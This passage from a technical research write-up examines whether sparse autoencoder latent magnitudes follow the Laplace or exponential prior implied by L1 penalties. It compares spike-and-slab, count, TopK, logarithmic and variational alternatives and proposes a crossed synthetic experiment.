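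Solving for the coefficients more accurately does not necessarily bring them closer to the true ones. Barin-Pacela and colleagues ran FISTA on dictionaries learned by SAEs, but this did not close the gap in recovering features because the learned columns pointed in the wrong directions. With the true dictionary, FISTA was nearly perfect on new combinations. In *SynthSAEBench*, SAEs that select latents one at a time reconstructed the data better by fitting the interference between features, without learning the true features. If the encoder agrees with exact sparse coding, then the amortisation gap is not the cause of a tail's shape, but the dictionary could still be wrong.

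### Circularity and the choice of λ

The penalty also helps produce the activations we use to test its prior, because it affects the dictionary, the thresholds and the share of zeros during training. Chaudhry and colleagues point out that the sparsity level is a property of the data in classical compressed sensing, whereas researchers choose it in interpretability. An SAE with 1% of its latents active may have that rate only because someone picked a λ that produces it.

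Repeating the analysis over several values of λ, say five spanning a factor of ten, shows how much the results depend on λ. It also tests whether the coefficients are exponential. Raising λ raises the soft threshold, but the mean amount by which an exponential variable exceeds a threshold is the same for every threshold. In the one-coefficient case with σ = b, the mean positive estimate is 1.18b at the threshold that matches the prior, and it falls towards b as λ increases. For a coefficient with a heavier tail, such as θ = 0.5, the mean rises at high thresholds.

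In Anthropic's three SAEs, the mean active magnitude rose with λ. Exponential coefficients could still produce this rise, because the figures average over all latents. If each latent had its own exponential mean, a higher threshold would remove more activations from the weak latents than from the strong ones, and the overall mean would rise. The dictionary also changes from run to run. To test the prediction, we need to match latents across runs by the cosine similarity of their decoder columns and compare each latent with its match.

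We can separate these causes by varying λ while using exact sparse coding on one fixed dictionary. If θ̂ still changes with λ, the penalty is changing the activations directly. If θ̂ changes only when we retrain, the change comes from the new dictionary or the new encoder.

We should also repeat the training with different random initialisations and check that θ̂ is similar for matching latents. Korznikov and colleagues suggest a stronger control, an SAE whose decoder columns stay close to their random starting directions during training (cosine similarity of at least 0.8). On Gemma-2-2B, their randomised baselines scored almost as well as ordinary SAEs on several benchmarks. For example, they scored 0.87 on automatically rated interpretability, compared with 0.90 for ordinary SAEs. If the activations of such an SAE have the same tail shape as those of an ordinary one, we can't attribute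 the shape to learned features.

### Sampling from the posterior

Drawing samples from the posterior avoids the distortion of the MAP estimate, because the samples should follow the prior when the model is right. *Learning and Inference in Sparse Coding Models with Langevin Dynamics* (Fang, Mudigonda and colleagues, 2022) does this for sparse coding. Ordinary sparse coding moves the coefficients downhill on the negative log posterior until they settle at the MAP estimate. Langevin dynamics adds random noise to each step, so the coefficients keep moving and, over time, visit each region in proportion to its posterior probability.

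Fang and colleagues used a prior in which a coefficient is zero with probability 1 − π and otherwise exponential with mean b. To sample from it, they used an exponential variable u with mean b and set the coefficient to u − u₀ if u is above u₀, and to zero otherwise, where u₀ = b·log(1/π). Because the exponential is memoryless, the nonzero coefficients are also exponential with mean b. For π = 1%, u₀ is 4.6b. MAP estimation can't use this prior because the posterior peaks at zero whatever the data.

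They tested the method on synthetic images made of horizontal and vertical bars, with coefficients drawn from this prior. With the correct dictionary, the nonzero posterior samples matched the prior, while two MAP methods often produced a sharper peak near zero. With a random dictionary, even the posterior samples did not match. The sampler also learned π from the data. The MAP methods required tuning λ, and no formula gives the λ that produces a known activation rate.

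The method used to estimate coefficients can change a study's conclusions. On patches of natural images, Fang and colleagues found that the average number of active dictionary elements stayed nearly constant as the dictionary grew. Earlier work by Olshausen, using MAP estimates, found that this number fell. Fang and colleagues suggest that the bias of MAP estimates and their own assumption that coefficients are independent may both contribute to the difference.

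To apply this to an SAE, we would keep its dictionary, sample the coefficients for many real tokens and compare the pooled samples with the assumed prior. A match is weak evidence when the data barely constrain the coefficients. *Benchmarking Simulation-Based Inference* (2021) notes that a method could pass this kind of check by ignoring the data and returning the prior. SAEs are at risk of this problem because many combinations of overlapping dictionary columns can explain the same x.

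The three-value coefficient shows how strongly the assumed prior can influence the averaged posterior. Suppose the true probabilities are 0.90, 0.05 and 0.05, but we assume 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1. The averaged posterior then gives 0 a probability of 0.73. This differs from the assumed probability by only 0.03, although the assumed probability is wrong by 0.20, and the gap would remain this small even with unlimited data.

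We can reduce this influence by using the averaged posterior as the new prior and repeating the calculation. This is a form of the EM algorithm, and each round makes the observed data at least as probable as before. If several quite different starting priors lead to nearly the same distribution, its shape comes mainly from the data. Otherwise, we cannot determine from the data whether the coefficients follow a Laplace distribution.

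## What trained sparse autoencoders show, and which priors fit better

As of December 2026, no published study appears to have run a Laplace or exponential goodness-of-fit test on the active magnitudes of trained SAE latents, so whether those magnitudes are exponential is an open question. The closest work is by Chapman and Farvardin, who fitted distributions to the features of convolutional networks. A few remarks about the histograms of individual latents bear directly on the question. Comparisons between latents are more common, but they test the prior's assumption that all latents share one scale, not the shape of the distribution.

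### Histograms of single latents

The most direct evidence is one sentence in an appendix, where Gao and colleagues report that the activation distributions of their latents often had several modes (peaks), especially in early layers. An exponential distribution peaks only at zero, and so does any mixture of exponentials, because every component falls steadily from there. Several peaks would therefore rule out both a single exponential and a mixture of weak and strong exponential responses.

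A single peak above zero would be much weaker evidence, because the encoder can create one. In the one-coefficient calculation of the previous section, the positive estimates have density proportional to e^(−f/b)·Φ(f/σ), which rises to a peak before falling whenever σ is below about 0.8b. TopK can also create a peak near the usual cut-off by removing the low scores. Neither effect easily produces two peaks, which are more likely to appear because the latent responds to several distinct things, each at its own typical strength. This would fit the early layers, where a vector still depends mostly on the current token.

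Gao and colleagues call the observation anecdotal and give no counts, so we can't infer from it what share of latents are exponential. But they describe one GPT-2 latent in enough detail to see how such a distribution affects K. This latent is active on about 30% of tokens. Its value is nearly always between 14.6 and 14.8 at the first position of a text, but at later positions it is much smaller and has no apparent meaning.

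Their texts are 64 tokens long, so about one in 19 of this latent's activations come from first positions. If the others were exponential with mean 1, K would be about 0.90, well above the 0.72 for θ = 0.5. The latent would look extremely heavy-tailed because of a narrow spike at one large value, rather than a gradual tail. Removing the first positions, as the checklist recommends, would bring K back to 0.42.

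The two densest latents in the same SAEs track position in the text, one getting stronger towards the end and the other towards the beginning. If a latent's strength rose in proportion to position, its magnitudes would be uniformly distributed and K would be about 0.19, lower than for a Gaussian. A single SAE can therefore contain latents with K above and below the exponential's value, for reasons unrelated to the penalty.

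*Finding Manifolds With Bilinear Autoencoders* (2025) gives a histogram of activations from a bilinear autoencoder trained without a sparsity penalty. The first latent responds to possessive pronouns such as "their" and "her", and 99% of its 128,000 sampled activations were smaller than 0.00002 in magnitude. The rest formed a long tail. Other latents' activations had roughly the same distribution, sometimes with a longer or denser tail. So a latent's activations can be close to zero on most inputs even without an L1 penalty.

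This histogram is weaker evidence about Laplace tails because a bilinear latent multiplies linear functions of the input together, which stretches large values. For example, squaring an exponential variable raises its K from 0.42 to 1.15. An ordinary SAE trained on the same vectors could have much lighter tails.

Interpretability researchers have also said informally that the activations of individual neurons often have exponential tails, which look like straight lines on a histogram with a logarithmic vertical axis. But a neuron in superposition mixes many features, so its tail may not match the tail of any single feature.

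### Differences between latents

Gao and colleagues define a latent's importance as its average squared activation over all tokens. They find that the logarithm of importance, compared across latents, looks somewhat like a Laplace distribution. This distribution has one value per latent, so it doesn't show how any single latent's activations are distributed.

If a variable's logarithm follows a Laplace distribution, the variable itself is also far from Laplace. If the natural logarithm of importance were Laplace with scale 1, 5% of latents would have more than ten times the median importance, compared with 0.1% if importance itself were exponential. This is evidence against giving every latent the same prior mean, as a single λ does.

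Much of this spread probably comes from differences in how often latents are active. Gao and colleagues found that the logarithm of the activation rate is roughly Gaussian across latents, with a single peak, whereas Bricken and colleagues had observed several peaks. In *Adaptive Sparse Allocation with Mutual Choice & Feature Choice Sparse Autoencoders*, Ayonrinde (2024) fitted a Zipf curve to the rates in SAEs that Gao and colleagues released. With latents ranked from most to least frequently active, the fitted rate is roughly proportional to 1/(rank + 6.8). The fit had an R² of 0.982, but the rarest latents deviated from the curve considerably. The two descriptions are compatible, since a log-normal distribution can look like a power law over a wide middle range.

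On this curve, the most frequent latent is active about 130 times as often as the 1,000th. The Laplace prior gives every latent the same distribution, so it cannot produce such a difference.

Zhang and Wang (2026), in *Rethinking SAE Evaluation*, measured how strongly activation concentrates in a few latents. For each input, they divided a latent's activation by the sum of all activations, a share they call dominance. If all latents behaved alike, ten out of 4,000 would account for 0.25% of the activation. Across SAEs with 4,000 to 128,000 latents, the ten most frequent latents together accounted for a median of 7.8% of the activation on an input, and the top 30 accounted for 13.0%. In some SAEs, the top ten accounted for more than 30%.

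The Zipf curve can explain these medians even if every latent has the same average strength when active. In an SAE with 32,768 latents whose firing rates follow the curve, the ten most frequent latents would then account for about 10% of all activations and the top 30 for about 19%. The concentration is therefore further evidence that firing rates differ, but not that magnitudes are heavy-tailed.

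Zhang and Wang also found that sparser SAEs tend to be more concentrated. Among GPT-2 SAEs, sparsity and concentration were positively correlated in 17 of 18 combinations of width and architecture. Zhang and Wang ask whether stronger sparsity splits features into finer ones or mainly suppresses the weaker latents. If it mainly suppresses them, the distribution of magnitudes across latents partly reflects the sparsity setting the researcher chose.

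### What synthetic benchmarks assume

Recent synthetic datasets use magnitude distributions that are far from exponential. The standard configuration of *SynthSAEBench* uses a Gaussian for each feature's magnitude, with a mean that falls from 5.0 for the first feature to 4.0 for the last and a typical standard deviation of about 0.5. For a feature with mean 4.5 and standard deviation 0.5, K is about 0.006. Such a feature is practically either off or on at a fixed level, although the benchmark adds variation by scaling specific features with the broader ones they belong to.

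The benchmark takes its overall scale from real data, the Pythia-160M vector lengths, which have a mean of 28 and a standard deviation of 5. On average, 34 features are present at a time. If they are perpendicular and each has strength 4.5, the vector's length is √34 × 4.5 ≈ 26. But if their strengths were instead drawn from an exponential distribution with mean 3.5, the lengths would average 28, with a standard deviation a little above 5. So we can't tell from the lengths which magnitude distribution is right.

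*Beyond SAEs* uses log-normal strengths with mean 1 and the K of only 0.03 calculated earlier. It varies the number of features and how unequal their frequencies are, because it is unclear which setting best matches real activations, but it does not vary the strength distribution. A method that does well on either benchmark can therefore recover features of nearly constant strength. It might do worse if real features have many weak occurrences, as they would if their strengths were exponentially distributed, because weak occurrences are the hardest to separate from interference.

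### Separating presence from strength

Both benchmarks treat presence and strength as separate quantities, and a prior can do the same. The spike-and-slab prior that Fang and colleagues used has density

p(z) = (1 − π)·δ(z) + π·exp(−z/b)/b

for z ≥ 0, where δ(z) is the spike at zero and the exponential term is the slab. The Laplace prior has only b, which has to describe both how rare a feature is and how strong it is. Fang and colleagues note that the Laplace is the maximum-entropy distribution for a given mean magnitude. In that sense it builds in nothing beyond the mean, and it expresses sparsity only weakly.

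Suppose again that σ² = 0.5 and b = 1, and that the feature is present on 1% of tokens. At a reading of 1, the probability that the feature is present is 1.7%. It rises to 50% at a reading of about 2.5 and 90% at 3. If the feature is present, its most probable strength is the reading minus σ²/b, which is 0.5 here. So the threshold should be about 2.5, but readings above it should be shrunk by only 0.5.

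An L1 penalty uses λ/2 both as the cutoff below which a reading is set to zero and as the amount subtracted from readings above it. With λ/2 = 0.5, a large share of noise would pass the cutoff and be treated as features, while λ/2 = 2.5 would reduce a reading of 5 by half. The table compares the L1 penalty with the other penalties in this section, all with σ² = 0.5. For the spike-and-slab prior, the table shows zero if the feature is more likely absent than present, and otherwise its most probable strength.

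| Prior or penalty | Reading of 1 | Reading of 3 | Reading of 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| L1, threshold 0.5 | 0.5 | 2.5 | 4.5 |
| L1, threshold 2.5 | 0 | 0.5 | 2.5 |
| Spike-and-slab, 1% present | 0 | 2.5 | 4.5 |
| Count penalty, threshold 2.5 | 0 | 3.0 | 5.0 |
| Exponential power, θ = 0.5, mean 1 | 0 | 2.6 | 4.7 |
| Generalized double Pareto, α = 1, ξ = 1 | 0 | 2.7 | 4.8 |

Sampling from the posterior under the spike-and-slab prior also removes the need to hold the columns at a fixed length. When Fang and colleagues did this, the column lengths settled without a constraint. With π fixed and twice as many columns as the synthetic images needed, the surplus columns shrank to almost zero length. When the sampler also learned π, it kept duplicate columns and halved the activation rate. These results come from small images, and sampling for every token in a language model would take far more computation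 than one pass through an encoder.

### JumpReLU and TopK as priors

A count penalty adds a fixed amount c to the loss for every active latent, whatever its strength. With one latent, the loss is (x − f)² + c if the latent is active and x² if it is not, so the best activation f is x when x exceeds √c and zero otherwise. This is JumpReLU with a threshold of √c, which is why Gemma Scope 2 can combine JumpReLU with a penalty on the L0 count.

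As a prior, the count penalty is a spike-and-slab with a flat slab, in which all positive strengths are equally likely. No proper distribution is flat over an unlimited range, so the penalty predicts no particular shape for the magnitudes that a histogram could contradict. It avoids shrinkage because it penalizes all positive strengths equally. If strengths were exponential, the table's spike-and-slab row would be more accurate, because some shrinkage would then be the right correction for noise.

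TopK corresponds to a prior that gives equal density to every non-negative code with at most k nonzero entries and rules out the others. *Sparse Autoencoders are Topic Models* derives TopK in a similar way, by replacing the limit behind the L1 penalty with a hard constraint on which topics can be active. The prior is again flat over activation strengths, but the latents are no longer independent, because each active latent leaves fewer of the k places for the others.

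Gao and colleagues measured shrinkage by fixing the decoder and the set of active latents, then adjusting only the strengths to minimise reconstruction error. The strengths rose on average in ReLU SAEs, as expected after L1 shrinkage, but showed no such bias in TopK SAEs. The adjustment closed only part of the reconstruction gap between ReLU and TopK. The rest must come from which latents are active or from the dictionary, so a better distribution for the strengths would not have closed it.

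They also found that training a ReLU SAE with a weak L1 penalty and applying TopK or JumpReLU afterwards is sometimes more efficient than training with a penalty strong enough to give the same sparsity. This two-step method combines a high threshold with little shrinkage, which agrees with the spike-and-slab calculation.

TopK's prior is also unrealistic in allowing every token the same number of features. Gao and colleagues themselves say a fixed k is probably suboptimal. Ayonrinde's Mutual Choice SAE sets a budget for a whole batch, so the number of features can vary by token. The Feature Choice SAE instead gives each latent a quota of tokens, and the quotas follow the Zipf curve. On GPT-2, both preserved more of the language model's performance than TopK at the same sparsity, and Feature Choice generally left no dead latents. The quotas fix the activation rates in advance, so the rates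 in such an SAE aren't evidence for the Zipf curve.

### Strength as a sum of contributions

The topic model produces exact zeros before the L1 penalty enters the derivation. Each topic receives a Poisson-distributed number of contributions with mean r, and the strength of each contribution follows a gamma distribution. The total is zero when a topic receives no contributions, which happens with probability e^(−r). If the gamma shape is 1, the strength of each contribution is exponentially distributed.

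For a rare topic with r = 0.01, 99.5% of the documents that contain the topic have just one contribution from it, so the active magnitudes are almost exactly exponential and the distribution is nearly the spike-and-slab prior. For a common topic with r = 1, documents often have several contributions that add together, and K falls slightly, to 0.39. A test on real latents could check whether the magnitudes of rare latents are close to exponential and those of common latents have slightly lighter tails.

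The derivation of the L1 penalty then removes the zeros. It lets the number of contributions grow without limit while each one shrinks, so e^(−r) goes to zero and every topic is present in every document. With s for the total strength and qₖ for topic k's share of it, the general penalty, measured on the scale of the log posterior, is

s/b + (1 − κ)·log s + Σ (1 − αₖ)·log qₖ

where κ and the αₖ are the gamma and Dirichlet parameters that must all equal 1 to give L1. Smaller values of αₖ favour sparser mixtures, which sounds like an improvement. But log qₖ goes to minus infinity as qₖ goes to zero, so the loss can fall without limit when any share shrinks, whatever the data. This is the same problem that prevents MAP estimation with a spike-and-slab prior.

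The reported results do not test any of these distributions. *Sparse Autoencoders are Topic Models* finds that topics built from SAE latents are more coherent than those of strong baselines, and comparably diverse, on both text and images. This supports using latents as topics, but it would do so equally well if their magnitudes followed a different distribution.

### Penalties with heavier tails

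If active magnitudes have heavier tails than an exponential, the most obvious change is to lower θ. An exponential power prior gives the penalty λΣ|z|^θ with λ = 2σ²/s^θ, where s is now the scale of the prior. For θ below 1, the shrinkage decreases as the reading grows. In the table, with θ = 0.5, a reading of 3 shrinks by 0.4 and a reading of 5 shrinks by 0.3.

This penalty is hard to minimise. With θ = 0.5 and a mean magnitude of 1, the best activation is zero for readings up to about 1.72 and then jumps to 1.14. The penalty is infinitely steep at zero, so zero is a local minimum for every reading, however large, and gradient descent starting from zero would never switch the latent on. Lu, Zhu and colleagues (2025) describe the general trade-off in *Sparse Autoencoders, Again?*. Penalties closer to the L0 count, such as Σ log(|z| + ε) with a small constant ε, can have many poor local minima,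 while L1 is easier to minimise but may leave more latents active than necessary.

A logarithmic penalty can avoid the jump if its constant is large enough. In *Generalized Double Pareto Shrinkage*, Armagan, Dunson and Lee (2011) study the prior

p(z) = (1/(2ξ))·(1 + |z|/(αξ))^(−(α+1))

where ξ is a scale and α controls the tail. The corresponding penalty grows as (α + 1)·log(αξ + |z|). With α = ξ = 1 and σ² = 0.5, the best activation is zero for readings up to 1 and then rises continuously, with ever less shrinkage. Armagan and colleagues show that the prior can give exact zeros, little bias for large coefficients and an estimate that changes continuously with the data. Their results concern regression with a known design, so they do not show what happens when an SAE learns its dictionary at the same time.

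Pooled coefficients also follow the generalized double Pareto if each one is Laplace and their inverse scales follow a gamma distribution. For α = 3, their pooled K is 0.69, although each component has a K of 0.42. A heavy-tailed histogram pooled over latents could therefore support either a logarithmic penalty for all latents or an L1 penalty with a separate weight for each. Only tests on individual latents can distinguish the two cases.

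*Bilinear autoencoders find interpretable manifolds* (2026) removes shrinkage by making the penalty independent of scale. It takes one latent's values over n tokens, subtracts a learned offset, and computes

(‖z‖₁/‖z‖₂ − 1)/(√n − 1)

This ratio, based on a sparsity measure by Hoyer, is 0 if a single token has all the activation and 1 if all tokens have the same amount. Doubling every value leaves it unchanged, so training cannot lower the ratio by shrinking all activations by the same factor. Because the ratio depends on all n tokens together, it does not correspond to an independent prior for each token.

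The ratio is lower when the magnitudes have heavier tails. For a latent with offset zero that is active on 1% of a large number of tokens, it is about 0.10 if the magnitudes are all equal, 0.07 if they are exponential and 0.055 if they have θ = 0.5. Training with this penalty therefore rewards heavy tails as well as rare activation. If the trained latents turned out to be heavy-tailed, the penalty would be one possible cause.

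### A separate penalty for each latent

The adaptive elastic net SAE of Chaudhry and colleagues gives each latent its own L1 weight and adds a squared term:

½‖x − Df‖² + λ₁Σ wᵢfᵢ + λ₂Σ fᵢ²

The weight wᵢ is a reference level divided by latent i's recent average activation, raised to a power γ and limited to a fixed range. The reference level is the average for the most active latents. For a single latent with reading x, the best activation is (x − λ₁w)/(1 + 2λ₂), or zero if that is negative. With λ₁ = 0.5 and λ₂ = 0.05, a frequently used latent with w = 0.1 has an activation of 4.5 when the reading is 5. A rarely used latent with w = 10 is active only when the reading is above 5.

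Read as a prior, this penalty gives each latent its own scale instead of one shared scale. If γ = 1, λ₂ is small, and the limits do not apply, each latent's prior mean is proportional to its average activation, zeros included. But the squared term multiplies the exponential density by a Gaussian one, which makes the tails lighter than a Laplace prior's. Chaudhry and colleagues added the squared term to keep the codes stable when columns overlap, not because magnitudes looked light-tailed.

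The penalty weights can also reinforce themselves, since a latent that activates less gets a larger penalty, which makes it activate even less. Training therefore starts with equal penalty weights and introduces the differences gradually.

Chaudhry and colleagues tested the design on synthetic data with 1,024 columns, 16 of them active at a time. When the columns were independent, the adaptive SAE had no dead latents and explained slightly less of the variance. When the columns strongly overlapped, about 41% of its latents died, while more than 95% of TopK's did at typical sparsity levels. None of the SAEs used the usual methods for reviving dead latents, which work well for TopK, so the gap could be much smaller when those methods are used. On Pythia-70M and Llama-3.1-8B, the adaptive SAE also had fewer dead latents, with competitive reconstruction.

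### Variational autoencoders

A variational autoencoder outputs a distribution for each latent instead of a single value. Its training loss includes the KL divergence, a measure of how far that distribution is from a chosen prior, usually a standard Gaussian. If the encoder outputs a Gaussian with mean m and standard deviation v, the divergence is

½(m² + v² − 1 − log v²)

Baker and Li (2025), in *Analysis of Variational Sparse Autoencoders*, apply this to SAEs in the hope that random sampling will push features apart. Their experiments use a one-layer transformer, with 2,048 latents and v fixed at 1. The divergence is then m²/2, the squared penalty that follows from a Gaussian prior. As expected of a squared penalty, it did not make the codes sparse by itself, so they had to add TopK. The combination reconstructed worse than plain TopK at every k they tried and had many more dead latents,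 though its features were slightly more robust on some benchmarks.

Lu and colleagues use the same Gaussian prior with a much better result, because their encoder learns v. An inactive latent can output pure noise, with m = 0 and v = 1, and its divergence is then zero. An active latent needs a small v to transmit a precise value, and at v = 0.01 its divergence is about 4.1 even if m is zero. The divergence therefore acts largely as a penalty per active latent, much like the count penalty. Their method, VAEase, multiplies each sampled value by 1 − v before decoding, which removes the noise from inactive latents.

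They report sparser codes than those of SAEs and ordinary variational autoencoders of the same capacity, without worse reconstruction, on images and language model activations. They also prove that the best solutions recover the structure of data that lie on several low-dimensional surfaces.

In VAEase, a latent that is inactive on 99% of tokens produces standard Gaussian noise on those tokens, so its sampled values match the Gaussian prior almost perfectly. But the values that reach the decoder are nearly all close to zero and look nothing like a Gaussian. The prior therefore appears to fit only if we plot the sampled values.

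### Why a better fit does not make a better penalty

*Beyond SAEs* gives a reason for caution about replacing L1 with a log-normal penalty, even if tests on every latent in an SAE show that a log-normal describes the active magnitudes best. Its method, ConSDL, solves the L1 problem separately for each input, then recalculates the strengths of the active columns without the penalty. It also discourages columns that are active together from becoming too similar. ConSDL recovered the dictionary and coefficients almost perfectly in all 16 synthetic settings, although the true strengths were log-normal and nearly constant, about as far from exponential as any distribution in this section.

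An ordinary ReLU SAE often failed on the same data. With equally frequent features and about 12,000 columns, its columns had an average cosine similarity of only 0.37 with the true ones. ConSDL also uses an L1 penalty, so a mismatch between that penalty and the strengths cannot by itself explain the failure. The encoder and the training procedure mattered more here than the shape of the prior.

Where shrinkage is the problem, recalculating the strengths of the active latents removes it without assuming a distribution for them. The L1 penalty is then needed only to select which latents are active. That selection depends on how rare the features are, how strong they are relative to the noise, and how much the columns overlap. A histogram of active magnitudes contains little information about rarity or overlap.

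A more accurate prior can make MAP estimation worse. For spike-and-slab coefficients, MAP estimation returns only zeros under the true prior but a usable code under the incorrect Laplace prior. This is a practical example of Gribonval's argument against inferring a prior from the penalty.

The penalty also shapes the histogram of activations, so refitting the prior to that histogram and training again could reinforce a distortion, such as the heavy tails that the Hoyer ratio encourages. Checking held-out likelihood does not prevent this, because the held-out activations come from the same encoder.

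A crossed experiment could show whether matching the prior to the magnitudes helps. SynthSAEBench lets users change the strength distribution, so one could generate three datasets with the same activation rates and directions but with exponential, log-normal and θ = 0.5 strengths. On each dataset, one would train SAEs with L1, logarithmic and count penalties, tune them to the same number of active latents, and compare how well they recover the true features over several random seeds. If matching matters, L1 should do relatively better on the exponential data than on the other two. If the same penalty wins on all three datasets, its advantage must come from something other than the match.
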